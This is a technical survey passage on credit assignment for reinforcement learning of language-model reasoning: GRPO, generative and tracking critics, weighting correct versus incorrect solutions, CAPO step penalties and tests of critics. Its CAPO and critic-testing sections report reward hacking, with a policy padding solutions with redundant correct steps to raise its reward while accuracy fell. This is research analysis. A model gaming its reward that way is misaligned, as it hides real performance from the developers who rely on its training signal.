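Even without resets, some solutions in an ordinary GRPO group share a prefix by chance. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that GRPO then already assigns credit to steps. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Three of the eight begin with the same two steps, and one of those three is correct. GRPO gives the shared tokens advantages of +1, −1 and −1 in the three solutions, a total of −1.

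A process reward model could score the shared steps by the average reward of the three solutions, 1/3. Normalising this score in the same way gives an advantage of $(1/3 - 0.5)/0.5 = -1/3$ in each solution, and the total is again −1. The shared tokens follow the same text in all three solutions, so their gradients are identical and the update depends only on the total advantage. The two algorithms therefore make the same update. The proof assumes that every token in the batch has equal weight and that training makes only one update per batch.

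This is the same averaging that makes uniform credit correct in the long run, but within a single group. It adds nothing to what GRPO already does, and the hidden scores are very noisy. The true chance of success after the two sound steps is 0.7, but about 22% of the time, at most one of three continuations succeeds and the shared steps get a negative score.

Its importance in practice depends on how much text the solutions share. Sullivan and Koller fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using groups of 36 and 6 solutions, and report that overlapping prefixes are very common, but these overlaps can be short. If two solutions agree on each next token with probability 0.9, the longest prefix that a solution shares with any of 35 others is about 35 tokens. With probability 0.99, it is about 350. In either case, most of the text in a solution of several thousand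 tokens would get plain outcome credit.

The analysis also revealed a flaw in GRPO's loss. Tokens in a shared prefix count once for every solution that contains them, so training changes the probabilities of common openings more than those of rare ones. The opening steps of a correct solution can even become less likely because other solutions with the same opening failed. Sullivan and Koller correct for this by adding a normalising factor to the loss. They report higher accuracy than standard GRPO and about twice the training speed, with negligible overhead.

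### A critic that reasons before it estimates

Shan and colleagues attribute the weakness of value models to their design. A conventional value model judges a partial solution in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Complexity theory shows that some value functions require a long sequence of dependent computations, which such a network probably cannot perform however wide it is. Their Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) therefore uses a language model that writes an analysis of the partial solution, then scores it from 0 to 10. The algorithm divides this score by ten.

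The theory covers worst cases, and nobody has shown that partial mathematics solutions are among them. Experiments give more direct evidence. Shan and colleagues trained conventional value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger models were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds. Generative critics had lower errors at every size, improved as they grew, and varied less.

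A value depends on who will finish the solution, so the prompt tells the critic the policy's size and its recent average success rate. Without training, even OpenAI's GPT-5 was a poor judge of the 8-billion-parameter policy's chances, with a mean squared error of 0.129. The critic first imitates analyses written by GPT-5 and then trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R_v = 1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

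where $r$ is the solution's actual outcome and $\hat v$ is the critic's estimate. On average, this reward is highest when $\hat v$ equals the true chance of success. The training reduced the error to 0.051. Leaving the information about the policy out of the prompt raised it to 0.058.

The trained critic picked the better of two candidate steps 71% of the time and the best of eight 33% of the time, compared with 60% and 20% for the conventional model. The trained critic's scale is coarse, since one point equals the entire effect of step 1 or step 2 in the running example.

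For reinforcement learning, Shan and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base and trained for 200 steps with each method. GenAC scores one segment of about 120 tokens at a time and uses $\lambda = 1$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Runs | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Other four benchmarks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
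| GRPO | 3 | 25.1 | 69.0 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| RLOO | 1 | 24.8 | 68.8 | 51.5 | 49.9 |
| VC-PPO | 3 | 26.2 | 71.3 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| GenAC | 1 | 30.0 | 74.5 | 51.7 | 51.9 |

GenAC finished one point above VC-PPO's average and 0.7 points above VC-PPO's best run. It led only on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of problems, and was slightly behind on the other four benchmarks. Shan and colleagues describe GenAC as clearly distinct from both baselines, but this is uncertain because GenAC was run only once. They also report that its lead was still growing when training ended.

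GenAC uses about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO. The whole run, including preparing the critic, used about 4.5 times as much as GRPO. All methods ran for the same number of steps, so the table doesn't show what GRPO would have achieved with the same computation. Shan and colleagues calculate that using longer segments, or training the critic on fewer of its own analyses, would bring GenAC's computation close to PPO's.

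### A critic that adds up changes

Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the conventional single pass and changes what the network predicts. A standard value model estimates each prefix separately, so nothing in its design links one estimate to the next. TPPO's critic outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ per position, which may be positive or negative, and adds up the numbers so far to get the value:

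$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

Each token shifts the log-odds of success, and these shifts add up along the solution. The design uses this consequence of Bayes' rule, which also links log ratios to success. In the running example, the log-odds start at 0 and change by +0.41, +0.44 and −3.04 over the first three steps, which gives the values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The critic can therefore represent the mistake as one large negative shift, and later estimates start from that lower level.

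Training needs only final answers. Cross-entropy compares the value at every token with the outcome $R$, and the gradient for the output at position $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial f_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V_t - R\big)$$

Each output therefore receives a training signal from all the later values it affects. Like TPPO, IPVRM (the prefix-trained implicit PRM) trains every prefix on the final answer. But TPPO's values are on the right scale for a baseline, unlike an implicit PRM's scores.

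Wang and colleagues trained on about 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions of up to 8,192 tokens. One of their baselines, SPPO, estimates a single success rate for each problem and uses it for every token. The averages below are percentages across seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base, 8 solutions per problem | Qwen3-8B-Base, 8 solutions | Qwen3-8B-Base, 1 solution | Qwen3-4B, 1 solution |
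|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 | – | – |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 55.4 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 64.1 |

TPPO's gains over PPO range from 7 to 10 points and hold even with one solution per problem, where GRPO cannot form a group. On programming tasks with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, TPPO beat PPO by 7 points on average. Its lead over GRPO shrank to only 0.9 points on Llama-3.2-3B (19.9% versus 19.0%).

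The baselines may have been weak. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO in Wang and colleagues' setup scored 19.7% on AIME 2024, 14.1% on AIME 2025 and 79.6% on MATH-500, while TPPO scored 25.8%, 22.3% and 85.4%. Shan and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and obtained 25.1%, 22.3% and 87.3%. The two groups used different training problems and settings, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a well-tuned GRPO run could close much of the gap.

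It is also unclear whether better step credit explains the gains. With a fixed policy, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of value changes measurably better than a standard critic trained with the same loss, but it was still close to guessing. It was correct 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the standard critic. For changes larger than their estimated sampling error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%.

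Wang and colleagues report a larger improvement, of 15 to 20 points, in how often the sign of the advantage agrees with a reference based on sampled continuations. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $R - \hat V_t$, so any estimate strictly between 0 and 1 makes it positive for every token of a correct solution and negative for every token of a wrong one. TPPO's sigmoid keeps its estimates in that range, while the standard PPO critic's estimates can fall outside it. Sign agreement therefore can't show whether a critic detects a faulty step.

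## Weighting correct and incorrect solutions differently

Even without a critic, a training algorithm must determine how much weight to give to raising the probability of correct solutions and lowering that of incorrect ones. In GRPO and RLOO, the baseline sets these weights according to how often the policy solves the problem. Other methods choose the two weights directly, train on only correct or only incorrect solutions, or assign finer-grained credit within incorrect solutions than within correct ones.

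### The weights hidden in GRPO and RLOO

Let $p$ be the share of correct solutions in a group. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

RLOO's advantages in a group of $G$ solutions are $\frac{G}{G-1}(1-p)$ and $-\frac{G}{G-1}\,p$. For a group of ten, this gives:

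| Correct solutions | GRPO, correct | GRPO, incorrect | RLOO, correct | RLOO, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | +3.00 | −0.33 | +1.00 | −0.11 |
| 5 of 10 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| 9 of 10 | +0.33 | −3.00 | +0.11 | −1.00 |

GRPO and RLOO both give the rarer outcome the larger weight, and in both, the positive weights on correct solutions balance the negative weights on incorrect ones. Compared with RLOO, GRPO gives relatively more weight to problems where nearly all or nearly none of the solutions are correct. With ten solutions per problem, GRPO's weights are 3 times RLOO's when one or nine are correct, and 1.8 times when five are.

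A short calculation shows what these weights do on average. Suppose correct solutions get a weight of $a$ and incorrect ones a weight of $-b$, and let $p$ now be the policy's true success rate. The chances of success and failure add up to one, so the average update is

$$a\,\nabla p - b\,\nabla(1-p) = (a+b)\,\nabla p$$

For a problem with success rate $p$, the expected gradient under RLOO is $\nabla p$. Under GRPO with large groups, it is $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. GRPO therefore gives a gain of one percentage point about five times as much weight at a success rate of 1% as at 50%. With groups of eight, this extra weight on hard problems is much smaller, because most groups at a 1% success rate contain no correct solution and contribute no gradient.

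GRPO gives its largest positive weights to rare successes, which is risky when some successes are lucky, because rare successes are the most likely to come from faulty reasoning. Suppose faulty reasoning reaches the right answer 2% of the time. If the policy reasons soundly in 1% of its attempts, about two thirds of its correct answers come from faulty reasoning. If it reasons soundly in 90% of them, the share falls to about one in 450.

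### The same average update with different noise

In the formula above, the average update depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum. With unlimited samples, training on correct solutions alone ($a=1$, $b=0$) would therefore have the same effect as training on incorrect ones alone ($a=0$, $b=1$), apart from complications such as dividing by length. With limited samples, the two differ in noise. If the gradients of correct and incorrect solutions are about equally large, the noise for a fixed average update is, up to a constant, $a^2p + b^2(1-p)$ with $a+b=1$.

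| Weighting | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights, +1 and −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| RLOO and GRPO | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Successes carry most of the information on hard problems and failures carry most of it on easy ones. The least noisy choice is $a = 1-p$ and $b = p$, which is exactly the ratio that a group baseline produces. A method that departs from this ratio needs some other benefit to justify it, such as more varied solutions. (Incorrect solutions tend to be longer and so have noisier gradients, which shifts the best ratio somewhat towards the correct ones.)

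### Imitating the correct solutions

The simplest way to drop one side is to sample several solutions, keep a correct one and train the policy to imitate it. Under ideal conditions this is enough to reach an optimal policy. Suppose the starting policy $\pi_0$ succeeds with probability $p$, and best-of-$N$ selection keeps a correct solution whenever one of the $N$ samples is correct. The probability of keeping solution $y$ is

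$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(y)\,\dfrac{1-(1-p)^N}{p} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\[2mm] \pi_0(y)\,(1-p)^{N-1} & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect}\end{cases}$$

Selection multiplies the probabilities of all correct solutions by one factor and those of all incorrect solutions by another. The policy that maximises a 0-or-1 reward minus a penalty for leaving $\pi_0$, with weight $\beta$, has the same form, because it multiplies each probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. The two distributions are therefore identical for the $\beta$ that satisfies

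$$e^{1/\beta} = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}$$

With four samples, $\beta$ is 0.37 at $p=0.5$ and 0.64 at $p=0.1$, so a fixed $N$ amounts to a different penalty for each problem. Discarding the remaining failures corresponds to letting $\beta$ approach zero. In that limit, the correct solutions keep their relative frequencies, so perfect imitation would not change the balance between valid methods. The argument assumes unlimited samples, a model flexible enough to match the distribution and a verifier that accepts only sound solutions.

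Keeping one correct and one incorrect solution per problem distorts their natural frequencies, so training that also penalises incorrect solutions needs to reweight the two terms. Imitating one correct solution gives an average update of $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$. Penalising one incorrect solution gives $\nabla p/(1-p)$. At a success rate of $p = 0.9$, the penalty contributes nine times as much as the imitation, and at $p = 0.1$ only a ninth as much. Multiplying the imitation term by $p$ and the penalty by $1-p$ makes both equal to $\nabla p$ again. If the imitation term is left unscaled, multiplying the penalty by $(1-p)/p$ makes the two match.

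### Training on incorrect solutions only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of correct and incorrect solutions separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems with eight solutions per problem. One run used only the correct solutions and gave every token in them a weight of +1. Another used only the incorrect solutions and gave every token a weight of −1.

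They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples for a problem are correct, the unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 is the share of problems the policy solves at least once in 256 attempts, so it falls if training eliminates valid approaches. The table gives both in percent.

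| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
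| Both, with correct weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Penalizing incorrect solutions without rewarding correct ones raised accuracy on MATH from 63.2% to 75.7%, within a point of PPO and GRPO, and left pass@256 unchanged. Training only on correct solutions reached a similar accuracy but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The MATH results are the strongest evidence because the test set has 5,000 problems. AIME 2025 has only 30, and the penalty-only model solved just two more of them than the starting model at pass@256. Pass@k also checks only final answers, so lucky guesses count. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 uniform guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

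In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off. The untrained model scores 94.5% on MATH with thinking on. With thinking off, the model reached 94.0% after training that only penalized incorrect solutions and 93.9% after GRPO, while training on correct solutions alone made it worse. Because the model already had the ability in its thinking mode, this experiment shows that penalties can bring out existing skills but not that they can teach new ones.

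### Why penalties preserve variety

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by what one update does to the policy's scores for possible next tokens. Let $\pi_v$ be the probability of token $v$, $z_v$ its score before conversion to a probability, and $y$ the token that the policy sampled. Their loss for an incorrect solution moves the scores in the direction

$$\Delta z_y \propto -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto \pi_v\,\pi_y \quad \text{for } v \neq y$$

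A correct solution reverses both signs. Suppose that, where the running example loses its minus sign, the policy gives the wrong sign a probability of 0.6, the right sign 0.3, and a different but valid continuation 0.1. The table shows the probabilities after one update of size 1.

| Next token | Before | After penalising the wrong sign | After rewarding the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.518 |
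| Right sign | 0.300 | 0.383 | 0.382 |
| Different valid continuation | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Both updates help the right sign by about the same amount, but the penalty also raises the score of the alternative that the policy didn't sample, while the reward lowers it. Under the penalty, unsampled tokens gain in proportion to their probability, so implausible ones gain almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an entropy bonus, a term often added to the training objective to reward spread-out probabilities, because the bonus can promote implausible tokens simply for being unlikely.

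The factor $1-\pi_y$ makes the update small when the policy gives a token a probability near 1. This protects ordinary grammar in failed solutions, but it also protects mistakes that have high probability. The formula applies to a loss on raw probabilities, whereas the training code divides each probability by its value under the previous policy. This removes the extra factor $\pi_y$, so penalties on rare tokens are much stronger in practice than in the formula.

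Penalties also stop changing the policy once it solves a problem reliably, while training on correct solutions keeps changing it. Suppose a policy solves a problem every time, using each of two valid methods half the time. Rewarding a sampled solution raises the probability of the method it used and lowers the probability of the other. These changes cancel on average, but in a single run they form a random walk, and one method can disappear by chance. Neither penalties nor GRPO would update the policy here, because there are no failures to penalize and GRPO's advantages are all zero. The measured entropy, or spread of the next-token probabilities, is consistent with this. It stayed near the starting model's level with penalties alone and dropped quickly with correct solutions alone, with PPO and GRPO in between.

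### How far the finding reaches

The two averages are the same, so the large gap between the two runs must come mostly from sampling noise, dividing by length and making several updates per batch. Penalising failures was less noisy than rewarding correct solutions in this experiment, because the starting model already solved 63% of the MATH test problems and penalties are less noisy when the success rate is above 50%. On problems that the policy rarely solves, rewarding correct solutions would be less noisy. Larger batches or smaller steps should narrow the gap, but the experiments used only one setting for each and so don't test this.

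Training with penalties alone may also have kept solutions varied because it changed the policy less. At a success rate of 0.9, GRPO's average update is 3.3 times as large as the update from penalties alone, although an adaptive optimiser would cancel part of this difference. Zhu and colleagues report that the run with penalties alone had a lower share of correct solutions on the training problems throughout training. A comparison at equal training accuracy would show whether GRPO loses more variety for the same progress. The PPO and GRPO runs also penalised the policy for moving away from the starting model, but the single-sided runs did not.

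When training used penalties alone, accuracy declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. To balance accuracy and variety, Zhu and colleagues also tried Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives correct solutions a tenth of the weight of incorrect ones. It matched PPO's accuracy on MATH, had nearly the same pass@256 as penalties alone and did not show the late decline. This weighting is the best ratio for limiting noise when the success rate is 91%, so it suits a policy that already solves most of its training problems. The results table has no run with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much the lower weight contributed. All the experiments used Qwen models.

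If training only penalises incorrect solutions, it never directly rewards a flawed solution that happens to reach the correct answer, but it doesn't penalise one either. As incorrect solutions become less likely, these flawed solutions can gain probability along with the sound ones.

### Clipping the two sides separately

Weights are not the only way to treat the two sides differently. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits PPO's clipped loss into one part for tokens with positive advantages and another for tokens with negative ones. With $\rho$ as a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, the parts are

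$$\mathcal L^{+} = -A\,\min(\rho,\,1+\epsilon) \quad (A>0), \qquad \mathcal L^{-} = |A|\,\max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon) \quad (A<0)$$

With the usual $\epsilon=0.2$, the upper limit on a rewarded token is 1.2 times its old probability. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, this limit never affects a token whose old probability is above 0.83. It therefore restricts how much rare tokens can increase but not common ones, which reduces variety.

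*VAPO*, following DAPO, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. If a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit in ten successive batches, its probability rises to 0.12, instead of 0.06 with a limit of 0.2. The paper keeps the lower limit small because a wider one would let penalties push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. In the earlier ablations, removing the wider upper limit lowered the AIME 2024 score by 14 points. Both the wider upper limit and the weaker rewards in Weighted-REINFORCE can protect variety, because a lower weight on correct solutions mostly restrains choices that are already common, while the wider limit helps only uncommon ones.

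### An extra loss on correct solutions

*VAPO* also moves in the opposite direction from Weighted-REINFORCE by giving correct solutions more weight. It adds an imitation loss on the set $\mathcal T$ of correct solutions in the batch:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{PPO}} - \frac{\mu}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal T} L_i}\sum_{i \in \mathcal T}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $L_i$ is the length of solution $i$ and $\mu = 0.1$. The paper's reason is that most attempts at hard problems fail, and learning by suppressing one error after another is slow.

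The extra loss has a stronger effect than its weight of 0.1 suggests, because it averages over only the tokens of correct solutions, while the PPO loss averages over all tokens. If correct solutions contain 5% of the tokens in the batch, the extra loss adds the equivalent of $0.1/0.05 = 2$ to the advantage of each of their tokens. If they contain half, it adds 0.2. The loss therefore adds the most per token when correct solutions are rare, which is also when they are less noisy than incorrect ones.

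This loss added six points in the same ablations. The results may differ from those of Zhu and colleagues because of the difficulty of the problems and how performance was measured. *VAPO* reports the average accuracy of single attempts, and training on correct solutions alone also gave the highest single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 in Zhu and colleagues' table. *VAPO*'s entropy ended lower than DAPO's. The paper describes this as a trade-off for stability and reports little harm to the final score, but without pass@k for large $k$, it is unclear how much variety the policy lost.

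The extra loss also does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. Every token in a correct answer reached by luck gets the same bonus as it would if the reasoning were sound, and the bonus is largest in the cases where lucky answers are most common.

### Penalising only the wrong steps

All these methods still give every step of a solution the same sign, which is more accurate for successes than for failures. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, each sound with a probability of 0.98, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The policy then succeeds 36% of the time, and its failed solutions contain about 1.6 wrong steps on average. Every step in a successful solution is sound, so rewarding them all is correct, but penalising every step of a failed solution also penalises the 97% that are sound. Real successes can contain wrong steps, because a model may correct a mistake or reach the right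 answer by luck, but rewarding all their steps is still more accurate than penalising all the steps of a failure.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, use a large language model as a judge to find the faulty steps. The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters or a Llama model with 70 billion, reads a complete solution together with the correct answer and lists the wrong steps. The prompt tells it not to mark a step as wrong merely because it relies on an earlier error. Each token then receives the reward

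$$R_t = C\,r - P\,\mathbb 1[\text{token } t \text{ is in a wrong step}]$$

where $r$ is the verifier's reward of 0 or 1, $C = 2$ and $P = 1$. The algorithm subtracts the mean of all token rewards in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

The subtraction changes what the rewards mean. For example, a group might have eight solutions, four of them correct, each with four steps of equal length. Each failed solution has one marked step, and so does one correct solution that reached its answer by luck.

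| Step | Reward | CAPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct answer | +2 | +1.01 | +1 |
| Wrong, correct answer | +1 | +0.14 | +1 |
| Sound, incorrect answer | 0 | −0.73 | −1 |
| Wrong, incorrect answer | −1 | −1.61 | −1 |

The wrong step in the lucky solution loses nearly all its credit. Sound steps in a failed solution still get a substantial penalty, although Xie and colleagues describe the method as preventing unfair penalties on correct parts. Sound steps are better protected on hard problems. If only the lucky solution succeeds and the other seven fail with one step marked wrong in each, the mean reward is zero, and sound steps in the failed solutions are neither rewarded nor penalized. However, the wrong step in the lucky solution then has an advantage of +1.26, so the method still reinforces lucky mistakes on hard problems, where they are most common.

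When all eight solutions fail, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so the group provides no training signal. CAPO gives an advantage of +0.58 to the sound steps and −1.73 to the steps marked as wrong. This makes the group useful for training, but it also rewards the policy for writing steps that are unlikely to be marked wrong, even when the solution fails.

### CAPO's results

The judge critiques each solution four times. Under the unanimous rule, a step counts as wrong only if all four critiques mark it as wrong, while under the majority rule two are enough. If each critique independently caught 70% of errors and wrongly marked 10% of sound steps, the unanimous rule would catch 24% of errors and wrongly mark almost no sound steps. The majority rule would catch 92% of errors and wrongly mark 5% of sound steps. Critiques from one model tend to share errors, so the real difference between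 the rules is probably smaller.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on three or four mathematics benchmarks. In the "GRPO with judge" column, the same large model judged only whether the final answer was correct.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO with judge | CAPO, majority | CAPO, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 18.4 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 23.7 | 22.0 |
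| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.8 | 33.7 |

CAPO beat GRPO on every model with either rule. Judging final answers with a large model brought no such gain, so the improvement comes from information about steps and not simply from using a large model. Neither rule was consistently better, and choosing the better one after seeing the results makes the gains look larger. Some gains also depend on small benchmarks. On Llama-3-3B, the majority rule and GRPO both scored 44.6% on MATH-500, and most of the majority rule's lead came from AMC23. Without AIME 2024, the majority rule's lead over GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.4.

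The GRPO baseline is also weak. On both Qwen models, it did no better than the supervised fine-tuning it started from. The learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was $2 \times 10^{-8}$, a fiftieth of the rate Zhu and colleagues used for a model of the same size, so GRPO may have trained too little. The results show that step penalties help when GRPO barely learns, but they don't show that the penalties would help as much in a well-tuned run.

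Xie and colleagues also varied the step penalty $P$ on Qwen2.5-1.5B with $C$ fixed at 2. Averaged over MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AMC23, accuracy was 29.3% for a penalty of 0.1, 30.2% for 1, 29.5% for 2 and 26.2% for 5. The first three are too close to rank, but the largest penalty clearly did harm. Solutions grew longer and the average reward per token rose while accuracy fell. With a penalty this large, the mean reward of a group can easily drop below zero, which gives every correct step a positive advantage even if the final answer is wrong. The policy can exploit this by adding long, simple, correct steps that don't help solve the problem.

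## Testing a critic and detecting reward hacking

CAPO's policy learned to pad its solutions even though the judge had not changed. Failures like this appear only when a policy trains against a critic, because training makes whatever the critic overrates more common. Tests on finished solutions cannot rule out such failures, but they take little compute and can identify a weak critic before a long training run.

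### Four tests on finished solutions

| Test | What the critic must do | What a passing critic can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Give its top score to a solution with the right final answer | The location of errors, and flawed steps behind right answers |
| ProcessBench | Find the first wrong step, or recognise that there is none | Steps after the first error, and how much a step helps |
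| PRMBench | Classify every step in solutions with planted errors | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Sampled success rates | Match the policy's chance of success from the same prefix | Whether the reasoning is sound |

Best-of-N selection scores a critic by how often it picks a solution with the right final answer. This accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of majority voting, which needs no critic. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained for PURE reached 62.6% on MATH when choosing among 1,024 solutions, against 57.4% for majority voting and 42.4% for a single solution. Best-of-N accuracy also depends heavily on which model writes the solutions. It cannot show whether the step scores have the right zero point for summing, because subtracting a constant from every step score doesn't change a ranking by lowest step score.

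ProcessBench tests the location of errors directly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions from twelve open models and had people with doctoral-level mathematics mark the earliest wrong step in each. Its F1 score combines two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}}+a_{\text{cor}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{err}}$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic locates the error at exactly the right step, and $a_{\text{cor}}$ is the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. A critic that accepts everything scores zero. One with accuracies of 40% and 95% scores 56, while one with 65% on both scores 65 despite its lower average. Finding errors is usually harder than accepting error-free solutions, as Gadetsky and colleagues also observed in 2026, so the two accuracies are worth reading separately.

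A low F1 can also come from a badly placed cut-off. Some PRMs give each step a numerical score, and a step counts as wrong if its score falls below the cut-off. For two such models, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and used it on the other problem sets too. The larger model's F1 was 70.8 on GSM8K and 21.0 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Part of that drop may be due to the cut-off rather than to how the model ranks steps.

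Among the same annotated solutions, those with right final answers contained an error in 3.5% of cases on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Such solutions help to explain why the two tests disagreed in the Qwen comparison. The labels are limited, though, because Zheng and colleagues kept only solutions on which at least three of up to five annotators agreed. They discarded about 30%, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

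*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests for nine kinds of weakness, including redundant steps, circular arguments, contradictions between steps, missing conditions and subtle traps. GPT-4o planted errors in correct solutions from PRM800K to create 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. People checked a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the changes. The main score, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of the F1 scores for sound and faulty steps, and random guessing scores 50.

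Many PRMs accept nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of sound steps correctly but only 21.2% of faulty ones. The open PRMs averaged 50.5 on detecting redundancy, no better than guessing. This is a serious weakness in a critic used for training, because padding consists of redundant steps, which the critic would often miss.

The best published scores come from models that predate the current reasoning models, so they don't show how well the best judges now perform. On ProcessBench in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led with 87.9, the best open model was QwQ-32B-Preview with 71.5, and the best PRM scored 56.5. In 2025, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM raised the best score for small PRMs to 73.5. On PRMBench in 2025, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking tied for the highest model score at 68.8, the best open PRM scored 68.2, and people scored 83.8.

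### Checking scores against sampled success rates

A developer can also test a critic on the policy's own problems by sampling continuations, as in the tests that showed that PPO's value models were weak.

Suppose the policy writes 32 continuations from each point in the solution with the lost minus sign, and two critics estimate the chance of success at the same points.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 (the mistake) | After step 4 |
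|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 32 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Sampled success rate | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Critic A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Critic B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Critic A's scores are too high by at least 0.2 at every point, while critic B's are off by about 0.12 on average, so B is the better baseline for this solution. But if training rewards the change in score at each step, A is better. A gives the mistake −0.55 and the harmless step after it −0.15, close to the sampled changes of −0.59 and −0.09, while B gives them −0.15 and −0.35. The developer has to compare the critics' score levels or their changes, depending on which the training algorithm uses.

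With 32 continuations, the drop at step 3 has a standard error of 0.10 and is clearly real. The rise from 0.59 to 0.69 has a standard error of 0.12 and could be noise. Reducing that error to 0.03 would take about 500 continuations per prefix. Comparing only large changes, or averaging over many solutions, takes less compute.

This test suits critics that estimate value. A PRM trained to judge correctness should give a low score to a mistake that doesn't affect the final answer, but the comparison would count that low score as an error. The sampled rates also include right answers reached through wrong steps, and they apply only to the policy that generated the continuations. Zheng and colleagues raise both points as objections to training PRMs on such rates. Developers want a value model to depend on the current policy, but they then have to repeat the test as training proceeds.

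### Why good test scores don't guarantee good training

Song and colleagues tested seven PRMs on PRMBench and in best-of-8 selection. The two rankings were unrelated, with a Somers' D of −0.05, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM came last on PRMBench and second in best-of-8. Much of the disagreement could be noise, because the best-of-8 accuracies ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, while the PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5.

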